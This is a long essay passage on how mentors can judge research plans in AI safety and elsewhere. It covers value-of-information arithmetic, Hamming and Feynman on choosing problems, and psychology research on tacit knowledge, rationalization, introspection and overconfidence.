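Test 2, which checks only whether confident false answers become rarer, is worth nothing to this developer. A pass puts H at 63% and a fail at 50%. Both are above 44%, so the developer adopts either way. Stanford's teaching slide *Value-of-Information* states the principle that information has no value if you will not change your decision. It adds that free information can't make you worse off, since you could always ignore it.

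*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for health policy modellers, distinguishes the value of a particular dataset from that of perfect information, which removes all uncertainty. If the developer knew whether H or R was true, it would adopt only if H were true, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Perfect information is therefore worth 6 − 2.8 = 3.2. A mentor can work this out before anyone designs a test. If every possible experiment would use resources worth at least 4, none is worth running for this decision alone.

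Comparing tests this way can also change which one looks best. The one-day test described earlier, which checks whether the model's answers vary more on questions it gets wrong, would be worth 0.98 to the same developer. That is 72% of the value of Test 1, which takes four weeks.

The value of Test 1 depends heavily on the developer's initial belief. At 60%, the test is worth 1.36. At 44%, where the developer is indifferent between adopting and declining, it is worth 2.67, its maximum. Above 76% or below 17% it is worth nothing, because neither result would change the developer's decision. Bickel, in *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information*, cites theorems from 1982 and 1987 that establish the same pattern for a broader set of accept-or-reject decisions, under certain conditions. So a researcher who wants their work to matter should look for people who are undecided, since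 the result won't change what enthusiasts do.

### "Informative whichever way it turns out"

The mentor needs to hear which decisions the results could change. Researchers often defend a plan by saying that they will learn something from either result, but almost any experiment will change what they believe. Test 2 would do so whichever way it came out, and the developer still has no use for it.

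When one person chooses between two options, at most one of a test's two results can change the decision. Suppose the developer would adopt without the test but decline after either result. Declining would then be better whichever result came up, so the developer should have declined to begin with. In the example, only a fail changes the decision, because the developer would adopt after a pass on Test 1 just as it would have without the test. The whole 1.36 therefore comes from the 44% chance that the test fails and the developer avoids an average loss of 3.09.

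The supposed-success question is not enough here. This developer will do nothing differently if the training works, yet the experiment is well worth running, so the mentor should also ask what people will do if it fails. By contrast, a developer that starts out at 40% declines by default, and the test's value comes entirely from a pass.

Both results can matter when the developer has three options. Suppose it can also make a cautious release that it is ready to withdraw, gaining 7 if H is true and losing 3 if R is true. At 60% this is its best choice, worth 3.0. It would adopt fully after a pass on Test 1 and decline after a fail. Different people may also act on different results. A pass might persuade a hesitant developer to adopt the training, while a fail might save another laboratory from writing its own 5,000 examples. If the researcher can name a use for each result, the plan can fairly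 be called "informative whichever way it turns out".

### When nobody can name the use in advance

Many scientists think it is a mistake to judge basic research this way. The argument came up in AI safety when Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued against the proposed links between interpretability and safety one by one. The proposed uses included auditing models for deception and predicting what future systems will be like. Charbel-Raphaël replied to the second that researchers had mostly used interpretability to explain behaviour after the fact, and also warned that successful work might help make AI more capable. A reviewer who asks who would act differently if the plan succeeds should therefore include people whose actions would do harm.

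The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in a comment that this was the wrong way to reason about novel science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* also argues that understanding systems better can have an impact in many other ways. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* offers the thought experiment of Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had invented their theories, how those theories would change the world.

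Newton and Darwin are a selected sample, though, because we remember them for work that succeeded. Plenty of people who couldn't say what their work was for produced work that served no purpose. And the people who act differently if a plan succeeds can be other scientists, so Darwin could have given the modest answer that naturalists would classify species differently and look for different evidence.

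In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) studied how far research strays from its stated purpose. They compared over 90,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health with the 1.2 million publications that came out of them, and trained a program to sort the publications into the agency's categories, such as diseases and research areas. Seventy per cent of publications had at least one category that the grant did not have, or 58% when similar categories were merged. In 11 to 13% of cases, the publication and the grant had no category in common.

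These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because a new category isn't necessarily a surprise to the applicant and the program made some mistakes. Still, two experts who checked a small sample by hand confirmed 18 of the 19 crossings into an unexpected disease. The publications appeared an average of 3.4 years after the grant started, so the study provides little evidence about uses that emerge decades later. It also gives little support to the view that only undirected research produces unexpected results. Disease-oriented and clinical grants produced slightly fewer unexpected categories, but grants awarded in response to targeted calls produced slightly more.

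A mentor can conclude that the use a plan names is often not the only one, and sometimes not the real one, which is a reason to give weight to how freely the researcher can change course. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists, and almost all of them brought up serendipity. One compared some funders to trains, which can reach only the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore.

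Reviewers can still ask what a plan would contribute even though research can have unforeseen uses, because those uses are more likely in some kinds of research than in others. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) argues that new tools often lead to surprising discoveries, which makes them partly predictable. Someone building a tool can say who would use it and what it would let them observe for the first time, without knowing what they will find. Someone who isn't building a tool can look up the last ten projects of the same kind and see whether anyone used the results. If people used the results of three, "I don't know what this is for, but three in ten of these turn out useful" is a respectable answer.

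Interpretability researchers disagree about how much practical use to demand of their work. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to judge the field by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions outside it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if methods have to beat simpler ones on practical tasks, the work that survives may not be the work that produced understanding. Both could be right about different plans. A researcher who promises a better detector should accept a comparison with a simple one. If they promise understanding, the mentor can ask what they expect it to help them predict, and judge them on that.

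### Chains that are easy to invent

It is easy to write a plausible story about how a laboratory result will improve the world, and researchers who need money write many of them. Chubb and Watermeyer's *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* examined the impact statements that British and Australian funders required. Many of the senior academics they interviewed thought exaggeration was almost inevitable when a project had no obvious practical use. The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research* quotes a British professor on these claims: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes." The interviews covered only two universities, so they don't establish how common this is, but they show that some academics can meet the requirement with statements they don't believe.

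The British funder UKRI dropped its separate impact statement in 2020. According to Science Business, it no longer wanted applicants to forecast precisely the long-term benefits of projects whose results are often unpredictable. However, UKRI's *Pathways to Impact* notice says that impact is now a core consideration throughout the application. LSE's *Works of fiction* (2020) instead suggests that reviewers should judge the pathway to impact rather than the promised outcome, since impact is only a prediction at the application stage.

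Judging the pathway helps only if each link is specific enough to be wrong. "The findings will inform developers" is too vague because it leaves out who will act and what they will do. A more specific link would be "The team that trains this company's chatbot will add our examples to its next training run," which the researcher can check with the team this week. The researcher should ask what the team would do after a pass, what it would do after a fail, and what it plans to do if the experiment never happens. Emailing such questions is probably the easiest way to test any link in the plan.

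Putting a probability on each link shows how weak a long chain is. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, a chain of five has a 33% chance and a chain of ten has 11%. The value of information should be discounted in the same way. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the developer will look at the result of Test 1 before deciding, the test is worth 0.34 rather than 1.36.

A hostile reviewer can abuse this arithmetic. Almost any plan will look hopeless if the reviewer cuts it into fifteen steps and gives each a cautious 80% chance of success, particularly if they forget that success at one step makes success at the next more likely. They may also overlook other routes to the same goal. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one works. When the product is absurdly low, it helps to ask directly how often similar projects have had any effect and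 compare the two figures.

### Hamming's important problems

The best-known advice about importance comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who spent thirty years at Bell Labs. In *You and Your Research*, the transcript of a 1986 talk, Hamming (2008) describes joining the chemists' table at lunch. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, and a week or so later which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important, and after that he had to find other people to eat with.

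One of the chemists, Dave McCall, said in the autumn that he had thought about the remark all summer and was glad he had, though he hadn't changed his research. He soon became head of his department and later joined the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard of the others again. Hamming took this as evidence that the question is valuable, but the evidence is weak. McCall went on with the same research, and a person who takes such a remark seriously may have been likely to do well anyway.

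Hamming says time travel, teleportation and antigravity are not important problems, despite their enormous potential consequences, because nobody has a reasonable way to attack them. Asking what a plan contributes if it succeeds can't detect this fault, because the question assumes success, and a successful antigravity project would outrank every other project in the department. So a mentor has to weigh a good answer about contribution against how likely the plan is to work. A researcher who explains the contribution well but is vague about the first experiment may have picked a problem that, like antigravity, nobody has a reasonable way to attack.

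Hamming also did not think each project had to be important in itself. He argued that famous scientists often stop producing because they will work only on great problems and no longer start the small projects that grow into great ones. In his view, the best scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind, and when a new idea bears on one of them, they drop everything else and pursue it. A mentor can therefore ask which larger problem a small project might grow into.

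The physicist Richard Feynman set a lower standard. Farnam Street's *Richard Feynman’s Letter on What Problems to Solve* reproduces his 1966 letter to Koichi Mano, a former student who seemed unhappy with the problems he was working on. Feynman told him that worthwhile problems are those you can really solve or help to solve, and that none is too small if you can do something about it. Feynman and Hamming agree that a researcher needs a workable way to approach a problem, but they disagree about whether the problem must also have large consequences. Feynman's standard is probably better for a student still learning the craft, because a finished small project teaches more than an abandoned grand one, but a funder with one grant and forty applicants has to consider consequences.

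Andy Matuschak, whom Olah also quotes, changes Hamming's question to ask what the most interesting problems in the field are, rather than the important ones, and why you aren't working on them. This is a useful check when a researcher has learned to recite what the field considers important.

### Does the question favour what is fashionable?

Requiring that somebody would act on a plan favors problems with an established audience. Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher in Olah's collection, says that most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors, and that most of his good work began with ideas that people called useless. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose useless-sounding ideas really were useless are seldom asked for advice.

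The objection is right about how mentors tend to ask the question. A mentor who has never wondered about a problem will find it hard to imagine anyone who needs the answer. But the value-of-information calculation favours neglected problems once it includes what other groups are doing. Suppose another laboratory is already running Test 1, and the two laboratories' results are independent given whether H or R is true. If the other laboratory gets a pass, the developer will adopt even if the researcher's own test fails, because a pass and a fail cancel out and leave the probability of H at 60%. The researcher's test therefore matters only if the other laboratory's test fails. This second test is worth 0.45, a third of the value of the first, for the same four weeks of work.

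## What separates grounded judgment from rationalization

A researcher may have picked a plan because the lab already owned the data, even if they can name the developer who would use the result, give a forecast, set a stopping threshold and propose a cheap first test. With different data, they might have defended a different plan just as well. A mentor can't reliably tell whether this happened from the researcher's confidence or eloquence, or even from whether they turn out to be right.

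### A judgment and the reasons for it

The researcher with grounded judgment gave H (honesty about ignorance) a 60% probability after good early runs, but would have said 25% after bad ones. Those figures are odds of 1.5 and 0.33, so good runs leave the odds 4.5 times as high as bad ones would have. The mentor may think a factor of 4.5 is too large for such small runs, but the two of them can argue about it. If another researcher would have said 60% either way, their judgment does not rest on those runs, however often they cite them.

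A grounded judgment can be wrong, for instance if the early runs went well by luck, and an ungrounded one can happen to be right. Confidence doesn't show whether a judgment is grounded or right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), written with Gary Klein, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would do, and he felt just as sure about new candidates after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

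A person can have a grounded judgment and still rationalize it, because rationalization is a fault in the reasons they give. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to take hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach together. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When asked how the idea came, one participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third of the participants mentioned Maier's hint. Those who had also seen a useless hint earlier all credited that one instead.

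The pendulum was a good solution, and the professor would have been right to keep it even if someone had refuted the story about the monkeys. Similarly, if a mentor refutes a researcher's stated reason and the researcher keeps the same judgment, the reason was probably a rationalization, but the judgment may still rest on something real that the researcher can't name.

### Four researchers who all say 60%

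| Case | What the 60% rests on | What the mentor hears |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded and well explained | Four small early runs | What happened in each run, and what would have lowered the figure |
| Grounded but hard to put into words | Dozens of similar training runs over three years | "The examples look right to me" |
| Ungrounded but fluent | The lab already owned the examples | A clear argument with references to published work |
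| Ungrounded and inarticulate | A liking for the topic | "I have a good feeling about it" |

The mentor can see only the last column. The experienced researcher who says the examples look right sounds much like the one who merely likes the topic, and the fluent researcher sounds much like the one who did the early runs. A mentor who judges by the quality of the explanation will therefore reject the experienced researcher's plan and approve the fluent researcher's. The mentor may never discover either mistake, because nobody carries out the rejected plan, and if the approved one fails, it can look like bad luck.

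### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell", as Nisbett and Wilson quote him. People can perform a skill or tell things apart without being able to explain how they do it. This is usually called tacit knowledge.

Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care who could detect that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses at first couldn't say. The researchers then went through particular incidents with them and identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

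A few of the signs of infection in the babies were the opposite of those in adults. A newcomer who had memorised the adult signs could therefore have given a much better explanation than the nurses and been wrong about the babies. The example suggests that a mentor who gets a poor answer to "Why do you think so?" should ask about particular cases before concluding that the judgment has no basis.

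### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about many things but mostly didn't. Both accept the view that a skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about the situation calls up what the expert has learned from earlier cases. They conclude that this requires two conditions:

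- The environment is regular enough for some signs to go reliably with what happens next.
- The person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

Nurses and fire commanders generally work with cues that predict outcomes, and have enough experience to have learned them. Stock pickers lack such cues, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A firefighter in a skyscraper with an unfamiliar kind of damage lacks the relevant experience.

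Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition by these conditions rather than by how sure the person feels. Confidence often reflects how well the evidence fits together, even when the evidence is flimsy and repetitive. A researcher who has read five posts about the same small experiment may feel, and will probably sound, as sure as one who has seen five experiments.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his hunches come true. Similarly, a mentor who gives favourite projects the best students and the most computing could come to trust their own taste because those projects succeed, even if the extra resources caused the success.

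Expertise is usually uneven, even within one field. Auditors can be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. In an early study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, experts in research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition. Even when a researcher has good instincts about training, the mentor should still ask for a calculation of how many questions the test needs.

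### How far AI safety research meets the conditions

The answer depends on which judgment the researcher is making.

| Judgment in the running example | When feedback comes | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training will make confident false answers rarer | Days or weeks | A measured rate |
| The model has become honest, not just cautious | Weeks, with a further test | Open to argument |
| The method will help with far more capable models | Years | May never be clear |

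Someone who has trained fifty models has had a real chance to learn the first kind of judgment but, like everyone else, little chance to learn the last. The last kind resembles long-range political forecasting, where Kahneman and Klein report that experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

In Neel Nanda's account of how researchers acquire taste, feedback on the design of an experiment can arrive within hours or days, while feedback on whether an idea was good can take months, and feedback on a strategic direction can take years. Nanda therefore expects people to become good at designing experiments well before they become good at choosing projects. He also thinks people generally feel conviction long before their intuitions are correct, and that taste often transfers poorly from other fields.

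A mentor's quick verdicts can partly make up for slow results, as Olah suggested. But a researcher who learns from those verdicts is learning to predict the mentor, which helps only if the mentor's judgment is grounded. Experts also tend to do better when what they judge stays the same. AI models keep changing, so a researcher's sense of what training does may come from models that nobody uses any more.

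A mentor has good reason to listen when an experienced researcher says "this run will fail" but can't explain why. The same researcher's feeling that a research direction will matter in ten years deserves much less weight without an argument.

### Experience or more reasoning?

Experience and reasoning ability are hard to separate in people, but researchers can separate them in AI models by providing or withholding records of past experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records from nine research settings, representing about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. They asked language models to predict how much a proposed change would improve an AI system, without showing them the result.

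In one setting, the models ranked 160 changes to a small language model, with or without access to 320 records of other changes to the same model. Wang and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how well the predicted order matched the actual order.

| Forecaster | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| 13 different models | −0.36 to 0.62 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 5, lowest reasoning effort | 0.61 | 0.89 |

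The weakest model with the records did slightly better than the strongest model without them. Without the records, raising Claude Opus 5 to its highest reasoning effort improved its score only from 0.61 to 0.65.

Records from other settings helped less. Across five settings in which researchers were training language models from scratch, adding records from the other four raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. Such records can also mislead. A simple statistical method based on the results of similar changes predicted that a variant of the Muon training technique would improve a model called Nanochat, because most such changes had helped other models. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse without any records, so general knowledge still matters when the new case differs from the old ones.

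These were language models, and every setting had an agreed score, so the comparison may not carry over to a person judging whether a model is honest. But the comparison gives a mentor some reason to be unimpressed by a long argument that refers to no past experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that three related training curves improved forecasts much more reliably than extra research did, which also supports this skepticism.

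### Why sincere reasons can be invented

The fluent researcher in the table needn't be lying. People can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice.

In the best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

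Nisbett and Wilson think that when people explain a choice, they work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, and that this feels like remembering. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows supports this. Participants read a file on a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts about her, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the woman and reported how each fact had affected their ratings, while outsiders who hadn't read the file guessed what the effects would be.

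Participants' reports of what affected how much they liked her correlated 0.89 with the outsiders' guesses but −0.31 with the real effects. Their reports of what affected how intelligent they thought she was correlated 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. So a correct explanation is not evidence of self-knowledge if a stranger could have given it.

These experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant experiment found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding, which people may be able to observe, with its psychological causes. Introspection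 may therefore be more reliable than sceptics claim, but that doesn't help the mentor much, because the mentor wants to know whether the lab's data caused the choice.

Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the experimenters compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned more for accurate answers, estimated the weights less accurately than that person did. But individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than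 chance, and people who rated themselves as introspective were not reliably more accurate.

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies put people in different conditions. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to notice how they chose and showed them the attributes on screen, while the shoppers had no reason to think about position. A researcher comparing projects can probably report fairly well that they cared more about safety than novelty, but they are less likely to know that they chose a project because their supervisor mentioned it first.

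### Reasons for choices people never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

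Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26% even when the experimenters counted everything people said afterwards. Independent raters found the reasons participants gave for switched faces just as detailed, emotional and certain as their reasons for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the switched face had. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a switch. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found that participants detected no more than a third of the switches when choosing jam and tea.

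Some participants may have noticed more than they admitted. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that people's pupils widened after switches whether or not they reported them, and suggests that people hesitate to speak up. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that participants reported switches more often when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Another recent experiment found no such social influence, so this isn't settled.

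The raters couldn't tell real reasons from invented ones by their detail or certainty. This finding is more relevant here than the swap itself, because a researcher would certainly notice if someone swapped their project for another. If the critics are right that participants were deferring to the experimenter, a researcher may also give good reasons for a plan they privately doubt when their mentor seems to favour it.

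### Signs a questioner can check

A mentor can start by changing a fact, for example by asking what would happen to the researcher's 60% estimate if two of the early runs turned out to have a bug. Checking those runs for a bug is even better, because people mispredict their own reactions. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, some students read an extract from a novel with one passage removed. They predicted that the passage would have increased the emotional impact, but it made no detectable difference to the students who did read it. If the estimate doesn't change, the mentor should try changing other facts before deciding that nothing would change it.

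Mentors give experts who struggle to explain their judgment a fairer chance by asking about particular cases. "When did training examples last look wrong to you, and what happened?" is easier to answer than "What makes a good training example?" Someone without experience can invent a case, but the mentor can ask to see the logs.

The mentor can check whether the researcher's reasons rule anything out. If "honesty is important and we have the data" would justify ten other projects equally well, it doesn't explain the choice of this one. The mentor can also show the researcher three old training sets whose results the mentor knows, and ask which one failed. A person with tacit knowledge can pick it out without explaining why. One correct answer proves little, since a guess is right a third of the time, but a guesser would get four such questions in a row right only about once in 81 attempts.

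The job-applicant experiment suggests comparing the researcher's reasons with an outsider's. The mentor gives a colleague, or an AI model, a one-paragraph summary of the plan and asks why H is likely to be true. If the colleague or model gives the same reasons as the researcher, they may be good reasons, but the mentor learns nothing from them about the researcher's own experience.

A scored record of earlier forecasts is the most direct evidence of grounded judgment, as long as the forecasts concern the same kind of judgment. A good record of predicting error rates doesn't show that a researcher can choose important problems. Few researchers have a scored record of choosing problems, because the results take so long, so a mentor shouldn't hold its absence against anyone.

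### What questioning does to a pile of plans

Suppose 100 researchers bring plans to a mentor and 30 of the plans are sound, meaning worth carrying out. Questioning is better than chance but imperfect: 80% of the sound plans survive it, and so do 50% of the unsound ones, often because someone defends them well. The survivors are

0.8 × 30 = 24 sound plans and 0.5 × 70 = 35 unsound plans.

So 24 of the 59 plans the mentor accepted are sound, or 41%. The mentor also rejected six sound plans, some perhaps from people who couldn't explain what they knew.

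These rates are invented, but they show how a mentor can question plans sensibly and still approve more bad ones than good. If the mentor has room for 20 projects, picking at random from all 100 plans would give six sound ones on average, while picking at random from those the mentor approved would give about eight. The questioning may still be worthwhile, because two extra sound projects could easily justify 100 conversations.

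In this example, the mentor would gain more by catching unsound plans that are defended fluently than by saving sound plans from experts who explain them poorly. If every sound plan survived, the share of sound plans among the survivors would rise only to 46%. If instead the survival rate of unsound plans fell from 50% to 25%, that share would rise to 58%.

A second check helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose the mentor looks at logs and past forecasts for the 59 surviving plans, and that 70% of the sound plans pass but only 30% of the unsound ones do, regardless of how well the researcher argues. About 17 sound and 10 or 11 unsound plans remain, so 62% are sound. Asking a colleague to repeat the original questions would probably achieve less, because a researcher who persuaded one mentor has a good chance of persuading another.

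## Whether giving reasons makes a judgment more accurate

Answering a mentor's questions can change what the researcher thinks. A researcher defending a 60% estimate for H (honesty about ignorance) might notice a flaw and lower it to 50%, or talk themselves into 75%. In psychology experiments, giving reasons has sometimes improved people's judgments and sometimes made them worse, depending largely on which reasons they were asked to give and when.

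### Reasons for and reasons against

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers simply chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, which took about three minutes a question.

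| | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (the difference) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |

The rise in correct answers could be chance, but the fall in overconfidence was statistically significant.

An error of nine percentage points can change a decision. If a researcher starts at 60% and would stop at 30%, a failed trial with 100 examples should lower their estimate to 36%, so they would continue. If they should have started at 51%, the same failure would lower it to 28%, and they should stop.

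A second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, tested the two kinds of reason separately. Participants chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave their confidence. Writing a reason for the chosen answer barely changed overconfidence, which was 9.8 points without it and 9.4 with it. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration significantly but modestly, with overconfidence at 7.4 points without it and 5.2 with it. People who wrote one reason of each kind improved less, and that improvement could be due to chance.

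Koriat and colleagues infer that people think of supporting reasons anyway, so asking for one adds nothing. In their first experiment, people's confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer, and hardly at all with the strength of their reasons against it. A mentor's most natural question is probably "Why do you think this will work?", but answering it repeats thinking the researcher has already done. Asking "Why might it not work?" is more likely to make them think of something new.

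It also seems better to ask for the contrary reason by itself. When people wrote one reason of each kind, the contrary one often just qualified the supporting one. In the running example, such a pair would be "The early runs went well, though there were only four." An independent objection would be that those runs could have gone equally well if the model had merely become cautious (R).

People find it hard to produce reasons why they might be wrong. Koriat and colleagues asked 66 volunteers for such reasons, and 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. So a researcher who answers "Why might you be wrong?" with another argument for the plan may not be dodging the question, and the mentor can ask again.

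### Does the benefit last outside the quiz?

Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt report in *Option Fixation* (2007) that later researchers had difficulty replicating the result, citing studies from 1982 and 1992. *Categorical Confidence* (1983), a report from the institute where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked, raises the possibility that asking for contrary reasons hinted to people that they should lower their numbers, without improving their sense of what they knew. A researcher can take the same hint when a mentor asks for objections, and will then lower a good estimate as readily as an inflated one.

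The best evidence on professionals comes from lawyers. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers to name the minimum outcome they would count as a win in a real case, and to estimate their chance of achieving it. They asked 212 of them to think first of reasons they might fail. Average confidence was 64.3% both in that group and among the other 269. About 57% of all the lawyers reached their goal, and those with more than ten years of practice were no better calibrated than the rest.

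This result is discouraging for the idea that a single question can cure overconfidence, but with groups of this size, a drop of up to about 3.7 points in the lawyers' confidence from giving reasons could have gone undetected. The students' confidence had fallen by only 2.3 points, and the rest of their improvement came from more correct answers. A student who thought of a good objection could switch to the other answer, whereas a lawyer already had the client and the case. Researchers are in the students' position before a project starts and in the lawyers' position afterwards, which is a reason to ask for objections while they can still choose another plan.

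Most of the lawyers' reasons concerned the facts of the case, the judge and jury, or the witnesses. Only 3% of the first reasons concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side, and 18 lawyers declined to give any reason. So a mentor may have to ask separately about mistakes the researcher could make, such as an error in the program that counts refusals.

In follow-up interviews, 66% of the lawyers said they had achieved their minimum goal, about nine percentage points more than actually had. Nobody had reminded them of the goal. A researcher with an unwritten stopping threshold could make the same mistake.

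### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested another way to get people to think about the alternative, in two experiments with 150 participants in total. One looked at how people judge new evidence on social issues, where they tend to be less critical of findings that suit them. The other looked at how people test their first impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite corrected their bias more than instructing them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

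An instruction to be unbiased also makes it obvious what the experimenter wants, yet it worked less well, which partly answers the worry about hints.

A mentor who says "Try to be objective about those early runs" will therefore probably achieve little. A better question is, "If the four runs had gone badly, would you have called them too small to count?" If the answer is yes, the runs are also too small to count when they go well, and the 60% needs other support.

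Sieck and colleagues tried a different method, in which participants judged the probability of each answer separately, as if they had seen no other. They thought people become overconfident partly because they settle on the more familiar answer and only try to explain why that one is true. In two experiments, the method reduced overconfidence. In the running example, the mentor would ask how likely R is without mentioning H. Suppose the researcher says 55%, having already given H 60%. Exactly one of the two is true in the example, so the figures should add up to 100%, and scaling them down puts H at 52%. The researcher may prefer another correction, but they now know they hadn't taken R seriously when they gave H 60%.

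Contrary reasons have also helped experts in a real-world setting resist anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number one has just heard. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the number had less effect on experts who listed arguments against it. A mentor who has already said "I'd have said 80%" can reduce the effect by asking why 80% might be wrong, though it would have been better to hear the researcher's figure first.

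### Explaining how it works

Sieck and colleagues cite a finding by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil that people generally believe their explanations are more detailed and complete than they are. In experiments published in 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, and then to write out step by step how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower afterwards.

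"How will it work?" is therefore a different question from "Why will it work?" The researcher can answer "why" by saying that the early runs went well, but to answer "how" they have to describe how 5,000 examples of admitting ignorance would teach a model to recognise its own ignorance on subjects the examples don't cover. In doing so, they may notice that they have assumed the model has some internal signal of what it knows. They can check that assumption with the one-day test of whether the untrained model's answers vary more when it is wrong.

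A gap in the explanation is a good reason to run that check but not to reject the forecast, which may rest on experience the researcher can't put into words.

### When analysing reasons makes things worse

Explaining the reasons for a good judgment can make it worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who just gave their preferences. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course both made choices that matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither.

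Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons can draw people's attention to criteria that don't matter much, which they then use to choose. They also suggest that evaluating many attributes can make every option look moderately good, so people distinguish less between them.

An experienced researcher choosing among three training sets might see at once that one is better but, when asked why, talk about its size and range of topics because those are easy to describe. If a mentor then has them score each set on ten criteria, the totals may come out nearly equal.

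Expert opinion is a questionable standard for judging jam preferences, since a student who disagrees with the experts hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that reflection could lead to a better-informed preference, but maintain that the change can have drawbacks. The effect of giving reasons also depends on the kind of judgment. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, measured accuracy objectively and found that explicit reasoning worsened performance on an "intuitive" task but improved it on an "analytic" one.

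Deciding whether a set of examples looks right is closer to an intuitive judgment, while deciding how many test questions the researcher needs is clearly analytic. For intuitive judgments, the mentor can have the researcher privately write down a quick verdict before asking for reasons. If giving reasons changes the verdict, they should keep both verdicts and score them when the result comes in. After a few dozen such judgments, the researcher will have some idea whether their revised verdicts are more accurate than their first ones.

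### Having to justify oneself to somebody

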